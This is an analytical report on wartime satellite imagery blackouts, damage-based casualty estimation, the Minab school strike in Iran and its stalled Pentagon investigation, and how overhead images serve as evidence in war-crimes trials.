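Replacing a photograph with radar also removes the details that matter most for accountability. Abdel-Ghani's summary of Ballinger's video lists two, the kind of building hit and the kind of weapon used. A 10-metre radar pixel might show that something changed at an address, but not a round hole in a roof, a playground beside it, or the spacing of impact points, which investigators used in Minab to argue that the strikes were precise.

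The Minab pictures were released without delay only because of when they were taken. On 4 March, two days before the first delay, Planet took the image that Human Rights Watch used. Under the 14-day rule, it would have come out on 18 March. If the strike had happened a week later, the indefinite hold would have kept the picture back until July unless Planet had made an exception.

The hardest problem to correct is that some places stay visible and others don't. After the war began, Vantor released some sharp images to the media, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but its occasional releases from the Gulf stopped within days. Planet decided case by case. If each side had 200 damaged buildings, and the public could see 90% of them on one side and 20% on the other, a count would find 180 and 40, a ratio of more than four to one despite equal damage. The remedy is to record the hidden places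 as "unknown", as the developers of HASTE did with buildings under cloud in Venezuela.

### What investigators used instead

On 6 May the Washington Post published a count of damage at US military sites, the best-known count made during the blackout. It started with satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated media, which had published pictures of more than a hundred strikes, many of them missing from public tallies. The Post's reporters identified the locations shown in 128 of the images and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images, as Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. They also laid the Iranian images over the most recent sharp images they could get from Planet.

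They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US sites. The equipment included several radar systems that warn of incoming attacks. A separate search of older Planet images found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from Iran's pictures.

Those ten structures are important evidence about how complete the count is. Iran had reason to publish its successes and leave out its misses, so the Post's total cannot show how accurate Iranian weapons were. The total is also a minimum, because the reporters needed older photographs to look independently for damage that Iran had not shown, and they had no sharp American images for strikes after 9 March. The Sentinel-2 check was good at catching a forged image of a burnt-out warehouse but much weaker for a damaged antenna, which may be smaller than one of its 10-metre pixels. Evan Hill, one of the reporters,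 told CJR that Planet's newer images would have made the analysis more precise and given his team full confidence that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

Others relied on radar. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, used a tool that maps damage across Iran and the Gulf from Sentinel-1 data. Its Iran Conflict Damage Proxy Map infers damage from changes in the radar echo, without anyone seeing the damage directly. The advice Racek and colleagues gave about their own radar test also applies to this map. It can help an investigator choose which places deserve an expensive photograph, but it is a poor way to find scattered precision strikes across a country as large as Iran.

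Coarse images did better when the damage was large. The New York Times used the EU's Copernicus programme, which runs the Sentinel satellites, to show how much of southern Lebanon's towns Israel had destroyed. A razed town covers thousands of 10-metre pixels, so sharp images are hardly needed to tell whether it is gone. Reuters used three kinds of Sentinel satellite to identify a suspected oil spill of dozens of square kilometres near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. For New Lines Magazine, Chris Osieck and colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran by combining weather satellites' views of the smoke with wind patterns and videos they had traced to exact places. The magazine bought sharper imagery from the European company Airbus when they needed it.

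| Substitute | Smallest detail | Worked best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar | About 10 m | Finding areas to examine | False alarms among scattered strikes |
| Sentinel-2 photographs | About 10 m | Fires, razed towns, checking other images | Cloud, small damage |
| Airbus photographs | Under 1 m | Confirming damage at a known site | Price, one site at a time |
| Images published by Iran | Under 1 m | Damage at US bases | Iran chose what to show |
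| Weather satellites | Hundreds of metres or more | Large smoke plumes | No view of buildings |

Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, according to CJR. At $200 an image, photographing each of the 15 US sites once a week for the 17 weeks from 9 March to early July would have cost $51,000. A large newspaper could pay that, but a small human rights group probably couldn't. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reported that energy traders, insurers and shipping firms were also turning to European suppliers, so newsrooms were competing with richer customers.

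Buying single images also doesn't replace daily coverage when nobody knows where to look. Logan Williams of Bellingcat told CJR that the frequency of Planet's images had helped his team find new stories. A buyer who has to name a location before paying can confirm a suspicion but will rarely discover an unreported strike. Damage was therefore most likely to go unrecorded where no witness could get a message out. Iran had imposed a near-total communications blackout after the civil uprising that began in December, and Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress pictures of Iranian attacks.

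### Faked images

When genuine pictures are scarce, a fake is harder to disprove. In June 2026, Ynet reported on AI-altered satellite pictures, dummy targets and psychological campaigns in the Iran war. In July 2026, after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected, Google paused a feature that brought AI to its satellite images. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, quoted one of them calling the opportunities for abuse "literally boundless". Brumfiel's NPR story illustrated the danger with an AI-generated picture of several fires on and near Kharg Island.

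That picture would be fairly easy to test. Sentinel-2 records infrared light, in which large fires appear bright, and NASA publishes daily satellite detections of fires. An investigator could also compare the layout of the oil tanks with an older photograph and check whether the shadows fit the sun's position at the supposed time. If the sky was clear and no other satellite recorded a fire on that day or the next, the picture is almost certainly false.

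A more careful forger could start with a real photograph and add a small crater, or paint out a real one to hide a strike. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images would not reveal either change if the crater were two metres across, because it would cover only about 3% of a pixel. The only good defence is another sharp photograph from a source with no stake in the dispute, which the restrictions removed. The Post could treat Iran's images as probably genuine because it had older American photographs to compare them with and large changes also appeared in the European Sentinel-2 images. A newsroom without either would have had to trust Iran or ignore the pictures.

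Genuine images can still mislead when the target is a decoy. An inflatable launcher leaves real debris when a missile hits it, so a program that compares photographs will correctly detect that something was destroyed.

### The argument over withholding

The argument for withholding images is that an attacker can use them to find targets and to learn whether a strike worked. Suppose Iran fires at 20 radar sites and destroys eight. If an American company then sells it photographs, Iran can aim its next missiles at the other 12. Without them, it has to guess which sites survived or fire at all 20 again, wasting eight missiles. CNN's picture from Port Shuaiba would have helped an Iranian officer learn whether the drone had hit the right building. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies criticised the indefinite hold but acknowledged, "You don't want adversaries using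 commercial imagery for targeting."

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from an American company. They had less need to, since Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia, according to multiple outlets. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. One of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024, according to the Financial Times. Another, MizarVision, published images showing US military activity. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, told the New York Times that China can easily supply pictures of the same areas.

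That reply weakens the case for withholding images but doesn't defeat it. Chinese and Russian help may come slowly, at a price, or with conditions, and every extra source gives Iran another chance at a clear view. The sanctions suggest that Washington thinks it can limit the Chinese supply too. But a blackout mostly harms people who have no such alternative, and an army with its own satellite loses the least.

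Lair mainly objects to how long the images are withheld. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR, and he doubted that the indefinite hold did more. He is surely right about aircraft, ships and mobile launchers, which will have moved by then. I think he is a little too confident about fixed equipment. An early-warning radar can take much longer than two weeks to replace, so a two-week-old picture of a wrecked one would still be useful to an enemy deciding where to fire. That is a reason to withhold pictures of a few bases for longer, but not pictures of Gaza, southern Lebanon and the whole of Iran. A formal order under the 2020 rules would have had to make that distinction.

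Critics also suspect that the restrictions were meant to hide embarrassing facts. Lair guessed that images of dead schoolgirls and American service members had led to the policy. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded Common Space, a nonprofit satellite project, told CJR that the administration was "restricting our own view of what's going on". Neither had direct evidence of the motive, and the National Security Council did not respond to CJR's questions. The first delay came days after stories that showed hits on American bases. That timing fits the critics' explanation, because the stories were damaging, but it fits the official one equally well, because Iran was still firing at the bases.

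Withholding images hinders accountability whatever the motive. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the blackout prevented independent checking when it matters most, in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. A government can deny a strike in that period, and if the denial lasts until July, later photographs may correct the record without reaching the people who believed it. Even the mildest version of Planet's policy, a 96-hour delay, was longer than that period. A delay that protects soldiers will therefore nearly always deprive investigators of their best chance to test an official account while it is still news.

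Greer proposes a satellite funded without government money. Common Space wants to build one for humanitarian and journalistic use, and would have to base it outside US control, raise the money for a launch, and keep hostile users out. Keeping them out would bring back the original problem, because Common Space would have to decide whose requests to refuse.

Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, worries more about the authority that satellite images have acquired. She told CJR that investigators increasingly need expensive commercial imagery to be believed about harm. Airwars also uses witness accounts, local reports and videos, and withholding satellite images does not weaken that evidence.

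## From damaged buildings to claims about deaths

Building damage visible in satellite images is strong evidence that a strike happened, and investigators use it to check reported strikes. Aid agencies use it to estimate how many people have lost their homes, for which it is a rough but useful guide. It is a poor basis for a death toll because the images don't show who was inside a building, yet people often cite damage as evidence about casualties, and some analysts are tempted to estimate deaths from it.

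Suppose a woman writes online that a missile killed her neighbours in a named street on 12 May. If photographs show their house standing on 11 May and in ruins on 13 May, the images confirm the place, date and scale of the damage, but not the deaths. Someone could invent deaths at a house that really was destroyed. An intact roof wouldn't refute her claim either, since a small missile can kill a family in a courtyard.

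### A thousand destroyed buildings

Suppose a map correctly shows 1,000 destroyed apartment buildings, and a census gives an average of 20 residents per building. About 20,000 people then have no home to return to. If the true average is between 16 and 24, the figure is between 16,000 and 24,000, which is precise enough for ordering tents. The figure leaves out people who fled undamaged homes and includes any residents who had already moved away.

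A death toll needs two more numbers:

deaths = buildings × residents × share at home × share of those at home who die

Say that between 5% and 50% of the residents were at home, and that between 10% and 40% of those people died.

| Share at home | 10% of them die | 20% die | 40% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 20% | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The toll could be anywhere from 100 to 4,000, and the satellite images give no basis for choosing a figure within that range. An error of 10% either way in the damage map would widen the range only to between 90 and 4,400, so a better map would barely narrow it. Interviews showing that between 20% and 30% of residents were at home would cut it to between 400 and 2,400.

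The share of residents at home during a strike depends on whether the attacker gave a warning, whether the strike came at night, and whether people had moved in with relatives. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers on a roof in Mosul's al-Jadida district brought down a house where families from the neighbourhood were sheltering. A US military investigation found at least 105 civilian deaths. A damage map would count the house as one destroyed building, the same as an empty one.

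Averages also fail when a few strikes cause many of the deaths. Official Iranian figures cited by Amnesty International USA (2026) put the number of children killed in Iran between 28 February and 7 April at 383 or more. The local prosecutor counted 120 pupils killed at the school in Minab, almost a third of that total. A damage map shows the school as one destroyed building, and even under the example's most pessimistic assumptions the estimate for that building would be four deaths.

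### Damage set against recorded deaths

Researchers have rarely tested how well destruction predicts deaths, but separate counts of each allow a rough comparison. For Gaza, the table uses UNOSAT's counts of destroyed buildings and the health ministry's count of the dead. For Raqqa, in Syria, it uses figures from Amnesty International and Airwars.

| Place and period | Buildings destroyed | Recorded deaths | Deaths per 100 buildings |
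|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, June to October 2017 | More than 11,000 | More than 1,600 | About 15 |
| Gaza, to 26 November 2023 | 10,049 | About 15,000 | About 150 |
| Gaza, from then to 11 October 2025 | About 113,400 | About 53,000 | About 46 |

The Raqqa figure covers civilians only, while Gaza's ministry doesn't separate civilians from fighters, so some of the tenfold gap comes from who was counted. This difference can't explain the change within Gaza, where the ratio fell by more than two thirds. By 2024 many people had left the most heavily bombed districts for tents, and troops were demolishing buildings in areas that residents had already fled. Many deaths also happened outdoors.

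Applying the ratio from the war's first seven weeks to the 123,464 buildings destroyed by October 2025 gives an estimate of about 184,000 deaths, while the Raqqa ratio gives about 18,000. The ministry had recorded about 67,700.

That count is incomplete, and lists of names are a better way to estimate what it misses. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip from Oct 7, 2023, to June 30, 2024*, compared three lists, from hospital morgues, a ministry survey and social media obituaries. Their method, capture–recapture, estimates the total from the overlap between lists. If one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names are on both, the first list includes 60% of the people on the second. If it includes the same share of everyone killed, the total is 1,000.

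The estimate was 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, with a range from about 55,000 to 79,000. The ministry had counted 37,877. The top of the range is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with 40 times in the example based on buildings. The method can go wrong if appearing on one list affects a person's chance of appearing on another. For example, a family that posts an obituary may also be more likely to fill in the survey, which would make the estimate too low.

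Human Rights Watch, SITU Research and the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds reported in 2024 that at least 8,034 more people had died in Mariupol between March 2022 and February 2023 than would have died in peacetime. They based this estimate on new graves, which they counted in satellite images of cemeteries and in photographs and videos taken on the ground. They also found 4,884 damaged buildings in the city centre, but did not use them to estimate deaths. They treated their death estimate as a minimum because some graves held several bodies and some of the dead never reached a cemetery.

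### How casualty recorders work

Casualty recorders start with a report that particular people died, then look for evidence for and against it. Airwars explains part of its approach in *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026). Airwars researchers collect news reports, social media posts, videos and official statements about an incident and publish every source. On land, they rely heavily on imagery and video to find exactly where an incident happened, for instance by matching a water tower in a video with one in a satellite photograph.

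Airwars gives a minimum and a maximum number of deaths and grades the strength of the evidence. It calls a strike "declared" only if officials acknowledge that specific incident. If no source names an attacker, it marks the strike "contested" and lists every party that could be responsible.

Researchers who rely on casualty reports count no deaths at a ruined building unless someone reports casualties there. This keeps guesses out of the total but omits people whose deaths nobody reported. Using names can also introduce errors, because a victim whose Persian or Arabic name is spelled two ways may be counted twice.

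The largest attempt to combine this work with satellite images was a study of Raqqa, which a US-led coalition bombed for four months in 2017 to drive out Islamic State. In an online project called Strike Trackers, Amnesty International asked volunteers to look through dated satellite images of a destroyed building and mark the last one that showed it standing and the first that showed it in ruins. More than 3,000 people in 124 countries looked at over two million image frames and established approximately when more than 11,000 buildings were destroyed.

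Amnesty could use those dates to check people's memories. If a family remembered a strike in mid-August and their building disappeared between images from 10 and 20 August, the images and the family's account supported each other. Amnesty's researchers also visited more than 200 strike sites and interviewed over 400 witnesses and survivors. Airwars gathered reports that people had published at the time.

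In April 2019, Amnesty and Airwars concluded that the coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians in Raqqa. The coalition had accepted responsibility for 159. The evidence is strongest for the 641 deaths that Amnesty verified on the ground. The rest depend on several sources reporting the same incident.

### What the strike video missed

The coalition judged claims mainly from its own records. Staff checked whether coalition aircraft had struck near the reported place at the reported time, and usually did not investigate a claim further if it matched no strike. If there was a match, they reviewed strike video and other intelligence. They accepted the claim as "credible" if they thought it more likely than not that the strike had harmed civilians.

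This method used information that outsiders didn't have, and it could expose claims about strikes that never happened. But a missing or misplaced log entry could cause a true claim to be rejected. The coalition eventually acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Airwars's minimum estimate was above 8,000.

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) examined how the US military judged claims about deaths. After suing the Pentagon, Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained 1,311 of its assessments of claims from Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had found 216 of the claims credible. Khan and her colleagues visited more than 100 of the sites and talked to survivors, which the military's assessors almost never did.

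The video sometimes included only seconds of footage from before the strike, and it could not show people inside houses or under trees. Viewers who expected fighters also tended to see them. In Ramadi in 2015, analysts saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building they thought Islamic State was using. A later review concluded that the object was a child, who died in the strike.

In July 2016 US forces bombed what they took to be three staging areas for fighters near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. The military later accepted that up to 24 civilians among the fighters might have died. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

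The military blamed mistaken identity in only 4% of the cases it accepted. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of the strikes and in nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The obvious cause of the gap is that assessors who replay the footage from before a strike see only what it recorded. If it shows no children, they may reject a claim that children died. The sites Khan visited were not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole air war, but the method is flawed whatever the exact figures.

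### The rise and fall of US civilian harm policy

The Pentagon responded in August 2022 with a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan called for specialists in the commands that run operations, a central database of civilian harm, and procedures to challenge early assumptions about a target. Congress established a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by law that December. In an instruction a year later, the Pentagon made much of the plan standing policy and told assessors to consider information from outside the military.

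Most of this work has since stopped. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year and had not recovered by July 2026, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm records. In May 2026 its inspector general described civilian protection work as largely "inactive". The Intercept reported that the inspector general also found the United States could no longer adequately protect civilians in conflict zones or track harm to them.

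The Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. A program could read witness reports much faster than nine people can and match them to strike logs, but it could not recover what cameras never recorded. If its developers trained it on past decisions like those in Khan's files, it would also learn to reject about five claims in six.

Nobody can show that a full staff would have prevented any particular death. Current and former civilian harm staff told ProPublica the same about Yemen and Iran, though they thought a full staff could have brought quicker inquiries and more openness. The cuts are more directly connected to the Minab strike. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that they stopped the centre from updating the military's no-strike lists, which were already known to be out of date.

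### The school in Minab

The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reconstructs the morning of 28 February. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in a building that had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Some pupils were officers' children, and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority. When news came at about 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran, staff began phoning parents and asking them to collect their children. One father collected his son and offered two young relatives a ride home, but they said their own father was on his way. The first father left for the supermarket with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

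By evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies. In satellite images from after the attack, Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, with the school destroyed, one building flattened and a large hole in another roof. NPR found evidence more damaging to the planners in older images, which showed that a wall had gone up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, at least ten years before the war.

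Lack of access was the main obstacle for outsiders. Iran had shut down the internet, and Human Rights Watch could not safely interview witnesses or relatives. Amnesty International (2026) spoke to a teacher, a Minab resident and a Baluch human rights defender, and had a forensic pathologist examine the evidence. According to IranWire, only one photograph of a child victim had appeared by the end of the first day, and outlets tied to the Revolutionary Guard published AI-generated pictures of the scene, giving sceptics a reason to doubt a real massacre.

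On 7 March President Trump said, without evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting a site beside the school, ProPublica reported. The United States uses Tomahawks and Iran is not known to have any. On 9 March Trump suggested that Iran might have some, but no official offered evidence for this.

Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that analysts had finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that these pointed to the United States. The Pentagon therefore had evidence of US responsibility at about the time the president was blaming Iran.

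### Two missiles, or two waves

In Airwars's record of the incident (2026), witnesses agree that more than one missile hit the school but disagree about the time between strikes. Fooziyeh Zakeri, an injured teacher, said she was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11:16 a.m. when a missile hit the school steps. She said another struck the building less than a minute later. An 11-year-old survivor remembered a gap of a few seconds.

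Two Red Crescent medics and a bereaved parent described a more deliberate sequence in Middle East Eye's *Iranian girls killed by ‘double-tap’ strikes on Minab school* (2026). They said that staff moved pupils to the prayer hall after the first explosion and that the second missile killed them there. A photo caption in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) puts the strikes 40 minutes apart, and other accounts put the second at 2:30 p.m. An education ministry spokesman counted three strikes.

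The short gap is the most believable because people who were inside the school reported it. It is hard to reconcile with a version of the medics' story in which the principal phoned parents between the two explosions, but the Associated Press found that staff had made those calls before any missile arrived. Pupils may still have run towards the prayer hall in the seconds they had. Later strikes could have hit other parts of the base in the afternoon. Smoke is already rising in the background of the Tomahawk video, so the explosions were not all simultaneous. The satellite image was taken four days later, so it cannot show their order.

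The gap between the strikes matters because it affects what the attackers could have known. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 15 kilometres a minute, so if the missiles arrived less than a minute apart, both were in the air before the first one hit, and planners had probably assigned both to the building in advance. If the gap was 40 minutes or three hours, a commander could have seen rescuers and parents in the ruins before firing again.

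### The names of the dead

The reported toll rose from 40 on the first day to 168. On 9 April Ebrahim Taheri, the Minab prosecutor, reduced it to 156 after further investigation. The force of the explosions had made many bodies unrecognisable, and forensic staff identified many of them by DNA. The only traces they found of Makan Nasiri, a seven-year-old boy, were a sweater and a shoe.

| Source | Total dead | Children |
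|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | Most of them |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| US senators' letter, July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Airwars, updated October | At least 157 | 123 |

Airwars found the names of 157 people in public sources and built family trees to link siblings and parents. It does not accept a government's list on trust, so it looked for independent confirmation of each name the prosecutor had announced, and confirmed 152. Another part of its record still gives 152 as the minimum, which is probably a figure left over from that check.

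The prosecutor's figure and Airwars' are closer than they look. The prosecutor counted a bus driver and an unborn child, and Airwars left both out of its minimum, the driver because it could not find his name. Without those two, the prosecutor's total is 154, and the counts differ by three children. Both lists include 26 school staff, seven parents and a technician from the clinic next door. The close agreement between the two methods is strong evidence for a toll of about 155 to 160, even though one of the counts comes from a government with an interest in the result.

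The higher figure stayed in use after it was corrected. Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup, and its negotiators called their team "Minab 168". In late November, Press TV's *Protest performance 'Remember Minab' held in Tehran* (2026) still gave 168 dead, more than seven months after an Iranian prosecutor had withdrawn that number. The letter that senators sent in July, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), used 175. The strike was grave without either exaggeration, and both make it easier to dismiss.

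### What the investigation is reported to have found

Everything known about the Pentagon's investigation comes from officials speaking without authorisation. On 11 March The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the school as part of the base (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in Oman Observer, 2026).

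Later leaks suggested that outdated files alone did not explain the error. An analyst had identified the building as a school, or at least questioned its listing, as early as 2019. But officials kept revalidating it as a military target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). CNN's sources said that senior commanders, rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

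In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the review, listed outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. The reported findings don't support the headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which blames AI alone. Software that draws on a wrong database will pass on its mistakes, but people left the database uncorrected for years and chose to ignore the warnings. It is also not public what the AI did with this target. Some targeting experts want more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal to check target lists against services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged the school, which had its own website.

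The third stage of the battle damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the imagery and intelligence about a strike, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such an important strike. They linked it to the agency's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. That assessment had contradicted the president, and the agency's director was later dismissed. A US official said instead that an independent investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources disputed this. Even if the official is right, the military was still bombing Iran while only a handful of officers could read what the interviews had revealed about the mistake.

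The general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. In May Admiral Cooper called the inquiry "complex" and promised to publish the results. Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", but later that month said, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence might have been to blame, then suggested that pictures of missile fragments could be AI-generated. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for a 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in less than a month.

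In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Anzalone (2026) reported in *UN Report*. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Senators had proposed withholding much of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until Congress received the unredacted investigation, according to WOKV (2026).

On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeated this and added that the report had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon is not known to have released it since.

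## Damage maps in war crimes investigations and courts

In September 2026 a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the Minab school was a war crime. A court could not convict anyone on that finding alone, because every element of a defined crime must be proved against a particular person beyond reasonable doubt. Satellite images can provide evidence of only some of those elements.

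### What a prosecutor has to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals under a treaty called the Rome Statute. A companion document, the *Elements of Crimes*, sets out the facts that make up each crime.

To prove the crime of attacking civilian objects, a prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack, that its target was not a military objective, and that the accused meant to attack a civilian object. The attack doesn't have to damage anything. Firing a missile at a school can be a crime even if the missile lands in a field, though no damage map would show the crime.

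An attack on a genuine military target can still be disproportionate. According to *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)* (Dahl, 2017), a lecture by a former Judge Advocate General of Norway, the statute makes such an attack a crime only if the expected harm to civilians is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage and the accused knew this when launching the attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids harm that is merely "excessive", so an attack can break the laws of war without being a crime under the ICC statute.

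To prove wanton destruction, the prosecutor must show that the accused destroyed protected property on a large scale, unlawfully and wantonly, and that military necessity didn't justify it. A damage map bears most directly on this crime because the damage is an element of the crime.

These rules cover occupations and wars between states. For civil wars, such as Sudan's, the Rome Statute has no general crime of attacking civilian objects or of disproportionate attack. Prosecutors have to charge narrower crimes, such as attacking hospitals or destroying an adversary's property without necessity.

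| Fact to be proved | Help from a damage map |
|---|---|
| A building at this place was damaged | Strong, once someone has confirmed it in a sharp photograph |
| When it happened | A window between two images |
| How much was destroyed | Strong for whole districts, weak for partial damage |
| A pattern across many strikes | Useful, if other records show what each building was and where the fighting was |
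| Who fired | Almost none |
| Whether the building was a military objective | Almost none |
| What the commander knew and expected | None |
| What the commander intended | None directly, though a pattern can support an inference |

The timing of destruction can make it more persuasive as evidence. If images show a district standing on the day an army took control of it and flattened two months later, combat is unlikely to have caused the damage. In Gaza, the number of destroyed buildings rose by about 11,000 between October 2025 and June 2026, and almost all of the increase came after the ceasefire. A prosecutor would still have to show who demolished the buildings and rule out a military reason, such as a tunnel underneath.

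Judges can be strict about inferring intent from where weapons landed. In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because shells had landed more than 200 metres from any military target in the town of Knin. The trial judges treated 200 metres as the limit of normal artillery error. The appeals chamber acquitted him in 2012, by three votes to two, after all five judges agreed that the trial judges had not explained where that limit came from. Defence lawyers could challenge the threshold a damage map uses to classify damage on the same grounds.

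The intent a prosecutor must prove also varies. The Case Matrix Network, which collects case law on each element of a crime, quotes two readings of this requirement for attacks on civilians. One, based on the ICC's rules, chiefly requires that the accused meant to make civilians the object of the attack. The other, from a 2013 ICTY judgment, also covers an attack launched "when it was impossible not to know" that civilians were the target. Images of a crowded camp taken before a strike would help much more under the second reading, if the prosecutor could show that the commander had seen them.

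### The attacker's own files

The best evidence of what a commander knew is usually in the attacker's records. Before a planned strike, staff estimate the expected civilian harm, which is the harm that matters under the law on disproportionate attacks. The battle damage assessment is made after the strike, so it can prove what the commander knew before the next strike but not before the first.

Suppose a commander approves 30 strikes on apartment blocks, each with an estimate of two civilian deaths. Assessments of the first ten find an average of 20, so he can no longer honestly expect two from the eleventh. If he approves it with the same bomb and the same estimate, the strike file is strong evidence that he knew the likely death toll. A map of the 30 destroyed blocks would be no evidence of what he knew.

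Damage assessment files can also matter for a commander who didn't order the strike. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If a general received an assessment and no inquiry followed, that bears on both what the general knew and whether they took those steps.

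Sometimes no damage assessment file exists. Israeli officers told +972 that the army had stopped checking whom it had killed after strikes on low-ranking militants. In such a case, a prosecutor would need witnesses to explain who stopped the checks and why. Their testimony could help show what a commander should have known, but it would be much weaker proof that he intended to kill civilians.

Governments seldom release these records, which they classify partly because an assessment reveals which sensors covered the target and how well. The Rome Statute lets a state object to disclosure that would harm its national security, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the court. Azmat Khan had to sue the Pentagon to get its assessments of casualty claims.

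Evidence that a government or agency hands over in confidence can conflict with the defence's right to see material that might help the accused. In 2008 ICC judges halted the trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga for months because prosecutors had collected documents under promises of secrecy and couldn't disclose them. Secrecy can also hurt an accused commander if the withheld file would show that the bombed building was an arms store.

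### Srebrenica and Timbuktu

International prosecutors first used satellite images in the Srebrenica trials at the ICTY, according to International Justice Monitor's *Satellite Imagery as Evidence for International Crimes* (2015). Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys after taking the town in July 1995, buried them in mass graves, and later moved many of the bodies. Rapach et al. (2024) write that aerial photographs, notably from American U-2 spy planes, were crucial to finding the graves.

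People interpreted those images, and investigators used them to decide where to dig. In testimony at the ICTY, the investigator Jean-René Ruez described a spot marked "disturbed soil" on an American aerial image. His team dug there in June 1996 and exposed six bodies, some with their wrists bound. Other images the team received in 1997 led it to graves that no witness had pointed out.

An image from about 2 p.m. on 13 July 1995 shows two buses outside the east end of a warehouse at Kravica. A survivor had said that a bus took him there before the killings. The image matches his account of the place, the day and the vehicles, and he could hardly have arranged that match. It can't show what happened inside the warehouse.

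Ruez's team found no shell casings at a riverside execution site, and he said that floods had probably washed them away. The presiding judge told him to leave assumptions aside. The judge also noticed a shed that appeared in one photograph of the warehouse but not in another, and Ruez had to explain that the pictures were taken about two years apart. An analyst who presents a damage map should expect similar questions about any building that differs between two images.

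Defence lawyers also use overhead images. Detektor (2008) reports that Dragan Obradović, a surveying expert called by the defence in a Srebrenica case, concluded from film footage and aerial images that 450 prisoners had been on a meadow at Sandići. He treated dark spots on the grass as groups of people. A count like this includes only the people present when the images were taken, not those guards had already taken away or had yet to bring.

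According to *The Use of Satellite Imagery in International Criminal Proceedings* (Harreiter, 2024), the ICC first used satellite images as evidence in the case of Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, who led attacks on mausoleums and a mosque in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012. Analysts compared images from before and after the attacks to show which buildings had been destroyed. Videos showed al-Mahdi at the sites, which the satellite images could not do. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016. Because he admitted the attacks, the case did little to test how the images would hold up if an opposing expert challenged them.

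### Gaza and El Fasher

UN investigators on Gaza have worked mostly from outside because Israel has not let them in. The UN Commission of Inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2021, combines satellite images with interviews, videos and official statements. Its investigators read the images themselves or rely on analysts at UNOSAT. In September 2025 the commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects. It based its finding of genocidal intent on statements by Israeli leaders and the pattern of the army's conduct, which included the destruction of buildings. A count of destroyed buildings could not establish that intent by itself.

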